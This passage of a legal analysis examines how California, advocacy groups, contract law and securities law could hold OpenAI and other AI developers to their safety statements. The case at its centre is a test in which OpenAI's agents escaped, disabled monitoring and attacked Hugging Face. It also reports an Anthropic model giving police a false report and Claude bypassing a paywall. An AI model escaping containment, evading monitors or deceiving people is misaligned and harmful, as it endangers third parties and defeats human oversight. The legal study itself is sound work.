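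Bonta also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and an order changing how OpenAI works. He probably wants the order most, since Boone's report opens with it and the complaint is largely about the risk of future incidents.

### Why public nuisance needs no promise

California's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as something that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include a blocked road and a factory that pollutes a neighborhood. The attorney general can ask a court to order a public nuisance abated, meaning removed or made safe.

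Even if OpenAI had never published a word about safety, California could still argue that the company's experiments endangered the public. At his press conference, Bonta said "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI can't defeat this claim by arguing that its safety statements were puffery, or by disputing which version of the framework applied in July.

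The claim has its own difficulties because the July attack hit one company, Hugging Face, which has reported limited damage. To show a danger to the public, California argues that a future loss of control could affect almost anything with an internet connection, including power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. A judge would have to decide whether that threat is real and substantial enough to already count as interference with a public right, even though no attack on a hospital has happened.

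A nuisance must also be unreasonable. Bonta says that OpenAI lacked the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". To decide whether the testing was unreasonable, the court would have to weigh the seriousness of the danger against the value of the testing, and then say which precautions would have been adequate. It could not take the answer from OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI's own standard might be too low.

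There is also no obvious industry standard to use instead. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If that is the normal practice, a court could find that OpenAI followed it and that the practice itself is inadequate. Judges have done this in ordinary negligence cases since at least 1932, when a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, though few competitors carried them.

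California courts have ruled both ways on nuisance claims over how companies marketed their products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021, an Orange County judge ruled against several local governments that had sued opioid manufacturers for nuisance and unfair competition. He found the governments had not shown that the companies' marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

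Causation is easier for California to show than it was for the opioid plaintiffs. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, whereas the drug companies reached patients through doctors. The lead-paint case suggests that knowledge of the danger will also matter a good deal, and OpenAI's statements are relevant to that question as warnings rather than promises. The California Attorney General points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

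If California wins, the judge will need to write a more specific order than the one the FTC lost in LabMD. It could require OpenAI to cut particular tests off from the internet, have a person available at all hours to shut an experiment down, and report each escape to the state within a fixed time. The judge can also order abatement only if the nuisance is continuing or threatened. OpenAI has been tightening its controls since the summer, so the judge may have to assess safeguards that did not exist at the time of the attack.

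### Nike's factories and the limits of free speech

OpenAI could also defend against the deception claim by arguing that its safety reports and blog posts are part of a public debate about AI, and that the First Amendment protects them much more strongly than it protects advertising. Nike made this argument about statements on its factories and lost in the California Supreme Court in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002).

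In the late 1990s, critics accused Nike of selling shoes made by underpaid and mistreated workers in Asia. Nike responded with press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers were paid in line with local laws and protected from physical and sexual abuse. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and false-advertising law, claiming that these statements were false. The lower courts dismissed the case because they considered the statements part of a debate on a public issue.

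The California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. It said that a court deciding whether speech is commercial, for the purpose of laws against false advertising, should consider three things:

- The speaker should be someone engaged in commerce.
- The intended audience should be buyers or potential buyers, or people likely to influence them, such as reporters.
- The content should be factual statements about the speaker's own products or business operations, made to promote sales.

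Nike met all three. The majority added that Nike was well placed to know whether the statements were true, and that a company with sales to protect would not easily be deterred from speaking. The dissenters objected that Nike's critics could say what they liked while Nike risked a lawsuit over every mistake in its replies.

Much of what California attacks would probably count as commercial speech under this test. OpenAI sells access to its models, and a claim that it tests them under constant oversight is a factual statement about its business operations. OpenAI knows far more about its test environments than anyone else. A court is unlikely to classify the statement differently if OpenAI says it did not know in July that its agents had escaped. In *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2022), the same court held that Sony's marketing of an album as Michael Jackson's singing was commercial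 speech even if Sony did not know that the vocals might be someone else's.

The purpose of each document would be easier to dispute. A post that tells business customers about OpenAI's safeguards closely resembles Nike's letters to athletic directors, whose universities bought Nike's products. A research paper on the difficulty of monitoring agents or an argument that Congress should regulate AI is much less like those letters. Safety frameworks fall somewhere between. OpenAI could argue that it now publishes its framework because SB 53 requires one, not to sell anything. That argument would be weaker for the *Preparedness Framework* than for a document written purely to comply with the law, because OpenAI was publishing and promoting the framework years before SB 53 existed.

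Some sentences might also fail the requirement that a statement be factual. A court might treat "our safeguards are sufficient" as opinion, even in an otherwise commercial document.

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in June 2003, after oral argument, without deciding the case. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wanted to decide it, thought Nike would probably win. Much of his concern was that California allowed anyone to sue, including a political opponent who had suffered no harm. California voters changed that in 2004, and private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property. Breyer was less worried about suits by public officials, so his objection has less force against Bonta.

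Nike and Kasky settled in September 2003. Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories, and admitted nothing. After five years of litigation, no court had decided whether its statements about the factories were true. The California Supreme Court's decision is still binding in the state, but it only allowed Kasky to try to prove his case.

During the case, Nike withheld some of the information its critics wanted by declining to release its corporate responsibility report for 2002, citing the legal risk. Its next report, in 2005, listed more than 700 factories that made its products and acknowledged problems in many of them. So the majority was wrong, at least for a few years, to think that commercial speakers are not easily deterred from speaking. The 2005 report was, however, more candid than the press releases that had led to the lawsuit.

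AI companies could react in the same way. SB 53 prevents a large developer from withdrawing its framework altogether, but much of what the public knows about escaped agents comes from reports that go well beyond a framework. Bonta is using some of these reports against OpenAI. Boone notes that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that its agents had been able to disable monitoring, and a research report the following month on how more capable models become harder to supervise. It seems fair for the court to treat these as evidence that earlier assurances were false. But if it treated each new admission as another violation, OpenAI's lawyers would have a strong reason to block further disclosures.

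### OpenAI's reply and the other California suit

OpenAI has so far replied only through the press. Barmann reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Pusateri added that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

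There is good evidence that other companies have the problem too. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, argue this against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint is dated November 12 and is also addressed to the superior court in San Francisco. The groups describe one case in which an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia's police a false report and another in which Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

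This is a weak legal defense for OpenAI, though. An attorney general does not have to sue everyone at once, and the company whose agents spent days attacking a third party is a natural place to start. The fact that the whole industry shares the problem may help OpenAI show that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, but it strengthens the deception claim. If every major lab knew that it could not reliably contain its agents, telling the public that the test environment was secure was more misleading.

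OpenAI's August statement may cause it similar trouble. According to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), the company promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. It also wrote that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems "absent sufficient safeguards". California's rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove earlier fault, so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. But the promised improvements are relevant to whether the danger continues, and OpenAI can be held to them as new safety promises.

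The advocacy groups' complaint relies on the same law as Bonta's, but while Bonta says OpenAI falsely reassured people, the groups say the companies have told the truth about the danger and are carrying on regardless. They quote AI executives' most alarming warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and comment that the companies "are not wrong". Both complaints could be right about different statements. OpenAI will surely cite its warnings in its defense against Bonta, as proof that it never told anyone its models were safe to experiment with. He could answer that a general warning about AI does not correct a specific assurance about the company's own test environment.

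Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can sometimes do this by showing that it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the defendant's conduct.

Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. The latest public development in Bonta's case is his November 22 newsletter, in which he wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). California defendants normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, and can often get more time, so OpenAI's first formal answer may not come until 2027.

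OpenAI will probably begin with a demurrer, but that may not produce an early ruling on its promises. In California, a demurrer must defeat an entire cause of action. If Bonta has combined the unlawful, unfair and fraudulent branches in a single cause of action, the judge could let all of it proceed because the testing may have been unfair, and decide later what "robust monitoring" means.

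## Promises as contracts: Musk v. OpenAI and California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI

California could sue OpenAI for deception over statements the company made to the general public. A contract claim is narrower, because the person suing has to show that the company made the promise to them, or at least for their benefit. But the remedy can be stronger. A company that loses a deception case can often comply by withdrawing the statement, while a court that finds a breach of contract can order the company to pay damages or, less often, to keep its promise.

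### What makes a promise binding

A contract needs terms definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. It also needs an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something to get the other's promise. A promise to the whole world can qualify. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), the seller of a flu remedy had advertised a £100 reward to anyone who used it as directed and still caught influenza. English judges made the company pay a woman who did, holding that she had accepted the offer by using the product. An AI company that offers a bounty for finding flaws in its safeguards makes a similar promise. But OpenAI doesn't ask readers of its *Preparedness Framework* to do anything, so they have no obvious way to accept it as an offer.

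Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise even if the claimant gave nothing in exchange for it. In California, the promise must be clear and unambiguous, and the claimant must have relied on it reasonably and foreseeably and lost something as a result. An ambiguous promise is therefore harder for the claimant to enforce, whereas under the FTC's rule ambiguity counts against the company.

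In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to its superalignment team. The person best placed to sue over that pledge would be a researcher who turned down another job to join the team. The researcher would still have to show that "secured to date" had a clear meaning. Courts can also limit the award to what a person lost by relying on the promise, so the researcher might recover some salary without getting the team the promised computing power.

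*Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) shows how specific the promise has to be. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo. According to Barnes, a Yahoo executive called her and promised to take her complaint personally to the staff who removed such profiles. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let her pursue a promissory estoppel claim based on that call. But the judges said a general monitoring policy would not have been enough, which suggests that an assurance of "robust monitoring" would be hard to enforce this way.

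### Doe v. Wal-Mart

Two months later, the same court interpreted a corporate code of conduct in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009). The code, which Wal-Mart included in its supply contracts, required foreign suppliers to follow local labor laws and meet standards on pay, hours, child labor and forced labor. Wal-Mart also stated that it "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to implement and monitor these standards. Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued, alleging that their employers routinely broke the standards and that Wal-Mart failed to monitor the factories adequately.

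The workers had not signed the supply contracts, so they argued that they were third-party beneficiaries, people who can enforce a contract because it was meant to benefit them. The judges held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories without promising to do so, which left the workers with no promise to enforce. They relied on the context. Wal-Mart had titled the paragraph "Right of Inspection", and the next sentence let it cancel orders from suppliers that refused to comply.

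The judges were interpreting a bargain between Wal-Mart and its suppliers, and a supplier had little reason to bargain for inspections of its own factory. Still, "will undertake" sounds like a commitment, and a shopper who read the code might well have assumed that someone was checking the factories.

A safety framework is harder to enforce than Wal-Mart's code because it usually isn't part of a contract. Even if it were, a developer could argue that a sentence about what its safety team "will" review only describes how the company has chosen to organize itself.

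### Musk's claims about OpenAI's founding

Elon Musk was better placed than the Wal-Mart workers because he had dealt directly with OpenAI's founders and given them money. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives about $44 million.

Musk first sued in California state court in February 2024, for breach of contract and promissory estoppel among other claims. He alleged a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence for humanity's benefit, and would share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. No signed document had that name. Musk relied on emails with Sam Altman and on OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which said it would seek to open-source technology "when applicable". OpenAI replied that there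 was no such agreement. Musk dropped the case that June and brought a new one in federal court in August.

By the time of the trial in spring 2026, Musk had two claims left for the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust can arise when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk therefore had to show that his gifts came with a purpose specific enough to enforce, but he did not have to prove a commercial bargain. His unjust enrichment claim was that the defendants had kept benefits they should not have.

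Musk's right to sue was uncertain, since California leaves most enforcement of charitable purposes to its attorney general. Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that he had lost any right to sue by giving money through an intermediary. Musk had named Attorney General Bonta as a defendant, and MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports Bonta's request for dismissal. In April 2025, Bonta's office also declined to join on Musk's side. According to Mathew's *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), the office did not see how the suit served the state's public interest.

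### What the jury decided

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, answered that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding a competitor.

The litigation exposed a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman wrote that it would be a lie for the founders to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they switched to a for-profit form three months later. OpenAI said Musk had taken the journal out of context. The entry might have helped show bad faith, but a private doubt in 2017 doesn't establish the terms on which Musk had given money since 2015.

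Court records also showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, according to the advocates' *OpenAI Report Card*. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked to delay models. His testimony had little to do with Musk's donations, but it is some of the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers.

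On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they answered only the first question on the verdict form. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, and the jurors found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

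Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury's role was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. When Musk learned of the plans is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the verdict.

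The verdict therefore doesn't clarify what OpenAI's mission means. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, describes such a verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts came with conditions, whether the mission ruled out a large for-profit business, or what "benefits all of humanity" requires. Their finding that Musk knew about the restructuring plans doesn't establish whether those plans broke a promise.

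Attorney General Bonta would have had more time to sue, because California law generally gives the attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable assets. But Bonta had made an agreement with OpenAI before Musk's trial.

### The agreement OpenAI signed with California

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, had authority over the nonprofit because it operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware. They pressed OpenAI to revise the plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal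 with California* (2025).

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, sets out Bonta's terms. Unlike Musk's alleged Founding Agreement, it is a signed text with a clear exchange, in which OpenAI made a series of commitments and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and both accepted that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve any dispute. The table lists the main safety terms, with an assessment of what that court could check.

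| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What a judge could check |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' priorities | The for-profit company's charter contains a clause making directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Easily, whether the clause exists; with difficulty, what the directors considered |
| Committee approval | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee gets an "effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions, through a separate contract | Whether that contract gives the committee this right; OpenAI has not published it |
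| Power to halt releases | The committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Whether the committee has the power, but not when it must use it |
| Committee chair | The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe all meetings of the for-profit's board | Nearly all of it |
| Teenagers and others | OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks" | Very little, unless OpenAI stops taking measures altogether |
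| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year, and senior staff are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter | Whether the reports and meetings happen |

When California Attorney General Bonta announced the deal, he said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreement promises less than that, because it mostly settles who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, and doesn't set a level of risk that OpenAI must stay below.

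The agreement also raises the *Wal-Mart* problem, because it gives the committee authority to halt a release but doesn't require the committee to use it. The nonprofit's directors owe duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law, which the agreement restates, so a committee that ignored an obvious danger could be in breach. But Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for poor oversight unless they acted in bad faith.

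Even carefully negotiated terms can be ambiguous. OpenAI agreed that, within a year, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise harsh, counts the requirement as met. But if "current" means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed, a new appointee does not qualify. A judge would probably accept Christiano anyway, because the term was meant to make the nonprofit's and the company's boards less alike, and he does that as well as an existing director would.

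The term on the mission has a more important qualification. OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's mission would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which on its face covers only the date of the restructuring. If OpenAI later wants to change the for-profit company's mission, the nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting. The agreement doesn't let him veto the change, but he could use the notice period to go to court.

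Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments by making them conditions of a formal Statement of No Objection. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office says the nonprofit's mission remains in place "after the recapitalization", wording that sounds more lasting than California's. Her office also explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

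Those beneficiaries probably can't enforce either agreement themselves. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had contracted with the government to train and hire residents of a poor Los Angeles neighborhood, and allegedly broke their promises. The California Supreme Court did not let the residents sue, because the government had not meant to give them that right. Members of the public who think OpenAI has broken its agreement are in a similar position. One coalition has asked Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments, according to the Economic Security Project, but he is free to ignore the request.

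### The agreement after the Hugging Face attack

Advocates had a detailed case ready within two months of the July attack. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) reviews both states' agreements term by term and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the requirement that directors consider only the mission. On June 27, according to the update, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The company later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on the evaluations involved.

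This is good evidence of poor judgment, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement. Employees made the decisions described, while the term concerns directors, and Not For Private Gain acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee played any part. Bonta would need board minutes or testimony showing that directors knew about the escapes and put profits first. OpenAI also has a technical defense, because it agreed that the charter would contain a clause about directors' priorities, and the charter does. Bonta could reply that a clause the directors ignored is not what he bargained for.

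The committee's powers are more relevant because they cover model development as well as deployment, and therefore cover internal tests. But authority over testing would not prove that the committee had to stop this test.

The agreement might have helped Bonta most in getting information. OpenAI agreed to work with his office before their regular meetings to ensure that the office received "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. Bonta could have asked the San Francisco court to enforce this term to get the incident records he says OpenAI withheld, but OpenAI would have answered that the term concerns preparation for meetings and doesn't mention such records. A subpoena was a more direct way to demand them.

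Neither attorney general appears to have sued under the agreements. Bonta's November lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation, which made the agreement with him, but the lawsuit's caption does not mention breach of contract. Under consumer law, he can seek a penalty for each violation. The agreement sets no penalties, and the state would struggle to put a dollar value on a breach. He has also given up little by waiting, because the agreement reserves his other legal rights.

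Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the update, now represents the advocacy groups suing OpenAI and four other developers. Those groups have no contract of their own to enforce.

### What customers' contracts leave out

A business that pays for access to a model has a contract with the developer, but the contract may not include the promises the business cares about. Many of the safety terms in developers' standard contracts restrict the customer. They typically forbid uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development, and let the developer suspend the accounts of customers who break the rules. The developer's own commitments tend to concern the customer's data, such as keeping it secure and not training models on it without permission. Promises about testing for catastrophic risks usually appear only in the developer's safety framework.

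OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 show how a company can keep its public statements out of the contract. OpenAI provided its services "as is" and disclaimed warranties to the extent the law allowed. It capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. An integration clause made the written terms the entire agreement, so a customer would have trouble adding a promise from an earlier blog post or framework.

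California law has an exception to that last protection for fraud. In *Riverisland Cold Storage v. Fresno-Madera Production Credit Association* (2013), the state supreme court allowed evidence of an earlier promise that contradicted a written contract when the evidence was offered to prove fraud. A ChatGPT customer could try the same argument, but would have to prove what OpenAI intended when it made the promise, which is also the difficulty with Florida's fraud count.

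The terms also sent most disputes to individual arbitration unless the customer opted out within 30 days. Arbitrators are private decision-makers whose rulings often stay confidential and don't bind courts in later cases. So even if a customer won a dispute over what a safety promise meant, other customers might never hear of it. But under *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), a company can't make California consumers give up the right to seek an order protecting the general public. And an attorney general who never agreed to arbitrate can still go to court, as the US Supreme Court held for a federal agency in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002).

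A large customer, such as a bank, may be able to negotiate better terms. It could attach a dated copy of the developer's safety framework to the contract, make compliance a condition of payment, and require notice before the developer changes the framework. This would solve the problems of exchange and standing and make clear which version applied. But if the bank attached OpenAI's framework without defining "sufficiently minimize", the two sides could still dispute what the phrase meant. The bank would do better to name the tests a model must pass and the scores it must reach.

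## Investor lawsuits over safety and security statements

Shareholders can sue over a safety statement that a company wrote for someone else, whereas a bank can enforce only a safety term it has negotiated. A system card or a customer web page can mislead investors as easily as an annual report can. This matters more for AI now that frontier developers have begun selling shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 IPO, breaking the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

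### What an investor must prove

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, a regulation of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An investor has to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of material fact, that the investor relied on the statement when trading, and that the falsehood caused a loss. The SEC can sue under the same rule without proving reliance or loss.

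State of mind is often the hardest element for investors to plead. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires the complaint to contain facts that support a "strong inference" of knowledge or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The Act also generally blocks discovery until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so investors need damaging internal messages before they can use discovery to get them. They usually get them from former employees, leaks or government investigations. If Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit makes OpenAI's incident records public, the company's investors could use them too.

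Reliance is easier to prove because *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) lets judges presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, and that anyone who buys at that price relies on them. A shareholder in a listed developer could therefore sue over a safety framework without having read it. OpenAI's current investors can't use this presumption because its shares do not trade on an open market.

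The company can rebut the presumption by showing that a statement had no effect on the price. The Supreme Court said in 2021, in a case against Goldman Sachs, that judges should consider how generic the statement was. Goldman had said that integrity and honesty were at the heart of its business, and an appeals court later refused to let shareholders sue as a class over such phrases.

Section 11 of the Securities Act is much stricter, but it covers only the registration statement, the document that a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public.

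| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement that could affect trading | The registration statement |
| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing reasonable care |
| Reliance | Required, but often presumed | Usually not required |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused it | The company must prove that something else did |
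| Who may sue | People who traded while the falsehood affected the price | People who can trace their shares to that registration statement |

Anthropic could therefore be liable for an honest mistake about safety in its registration statement, but not for the same mistake in a blog post. Section 11 claims get harder to bring over time, though, because buyers must show that they bought registered shares, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Once employees and early investors sell their unregistered shares, a buyer on the stock exchange may be unable to show this.

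### Opinions, silence and predictions

Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

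The same reasoning would apply if OpenAI went public and repeated to investors that "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Investors could not win just by proving that the safeguards were inadequate. They might win if OpenAI had skipped tests that readers would expect it to run before stating that belief, or had reached the belief against the advice of most of its experts. One researcher's worries would probably not be enough, since Kagan wrote that a company need not disclose the doubts of a single junior lawyer whom six senior colleagues had overruled.

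Complete silence is usually safe under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Macquarie Infrastructure stored a high-sulfur fuel oil and did not tell investors that a coming international limit on sulfur threatened that business. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can sue under that provision over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the company to disclose the information. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. Similarly, a developer that never mentions its jailbreak tests is silent, but one that publishes only the tests its model passed may be telling a half-truth. Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that the law requires in a registration statement.

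The 1995 statute created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. It shields a company from private suits over a prediction or plan that came with meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. A promise to pause training if a model became too dangerous would probably qualify as forward-looking, but a statement that the company already monitors every test would not. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor, so Anthropic cannot use it for its offering documents, though courts also apply an older doctrine that gives some protection to predictions accompanied by specific warnings.

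### SolarWinds and its security statement

The best example of a court sorting a technology company's assurances in this way is the SEC's case against SolarWinds. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that businesses and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Hackers working for a foreign government hid malicious code in Orion's updates and used it to break into customers' systems. The company disclosed the attack, known as Sunburst, in December 2020.

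SolarWinds posted a "Security Statement" for customers on its website before it went public in 2018 and kept it there afterward. In it, the company said it gave employees only the access their jobs required, enforced complex passwords, monitored its network, developed software through a secure process, and followed a recognized federal cybersecurity framework.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The agency amended its complaint the following February to add details about what they knew, as Gibson Dunn's *Dismissal of Much of SEC's SolarWinds Complaint Has Potentially Broad Implications* recounts. It alleged that:

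- SolarWinds routinely gave employees administrator rights they did not need.
- An important server had the password "solarwinds123".
- A network engineer warned in 2018 that an intruder could use the remote-access system to do almost anything without being noticed until it was too late.
- Brown wrote in a presentation that year that the company's critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state".
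- A manager acknowledged in an email that the company was not doing some of what it described in the section on secure development, and said that teams would begin doing it during 2018.

The last allegation shows how a company can make a false statement by describing a goal as already achieved. SolarWinds may have intended to adopt a secure development process, but it told customers that it already had one.

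Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case on July 18, 2024. He let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed, focusing on what it said about access controls and passwords, where the alleged gap between the company's statements and its practices was widest. He rejected SolarWinds' argument that it had written the statement for customers, not investors. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC v. SolarWinds Update* quotes his view that "false statements on public websites" can support liability, and Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* notes that the page was still public after the company listed its shares. Engelmayer also considered security central to SolarWinds' business because its software customers cared a great deal about it.

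The judge dismissed the claims over Brown's blog posts, podcasts and press releases, in which SolarWinds said, for example, that it placed a premium on the security of its products. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* reports that he called these statements puffery. Brown had promoted the company's security both there and in the Security Statement, so his knowledge cannot explain the different outcomes. Unlike most of the blog posts, the Security Statement described specific practices that the SEC could compare with records.

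Engelmayer also found the company's warnings to investors adequate. SolarWinds had told them in stark terms that hackers might break in and do serious damage, and he did not require it to list its weaknesses or to revise the warning after two customers reported suspicious activity in 2020. He rejected the claims about the company's first announcements after the attack because they relied largely on hindsight and speculation, according to JD Supra's *Judge dismisses most of SEC's suit against SolarWinds over cybersecurity disclosures*.

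The surviving claims never reached trial. On July 2, 2025, before any ruling on summary judgment, the parties told Engelmayer that they had agreed in principle to settle. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) explains that the settlement never materialized. On November 20 the SEC dropped the case for good, and SolarWinds and Brown gave up only their right to bring claims against the government. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion". It did not concede that the Security Statement was true, and no court decided whether it was. SolarWinds' shareholders had more success with their own suit in Texas, which was partly over the same web page and settled for $26 million.

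American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that security executives had feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and discourage staff from writing down weaknesses. AI companies have the same reason to worry, since a red team (staff who attack a model to find its flaws) is useful only if it reports bad news. But the internal warnings at SolarWinds put the company at risk mainly because its website contradicted them. The company could have reduced that risk by correcting the website, without discouraging staff from writing warnings.

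### Mines, oil rigs, aircraft and an ethics code

Investors have also sued over assurances about physical safety, usually after people died. Three of the best-known cases went at least partly against the company. The fourth case in the table concerned regulatory compliance, and the company won.

| Company | What it told the public | What contradicted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy | Its rate of lost-time injuries was low and better than the industry's | Massey allegedly undercounted injuries; an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010 | A judge let the suit proceed in 2012; it settled for $265 million |
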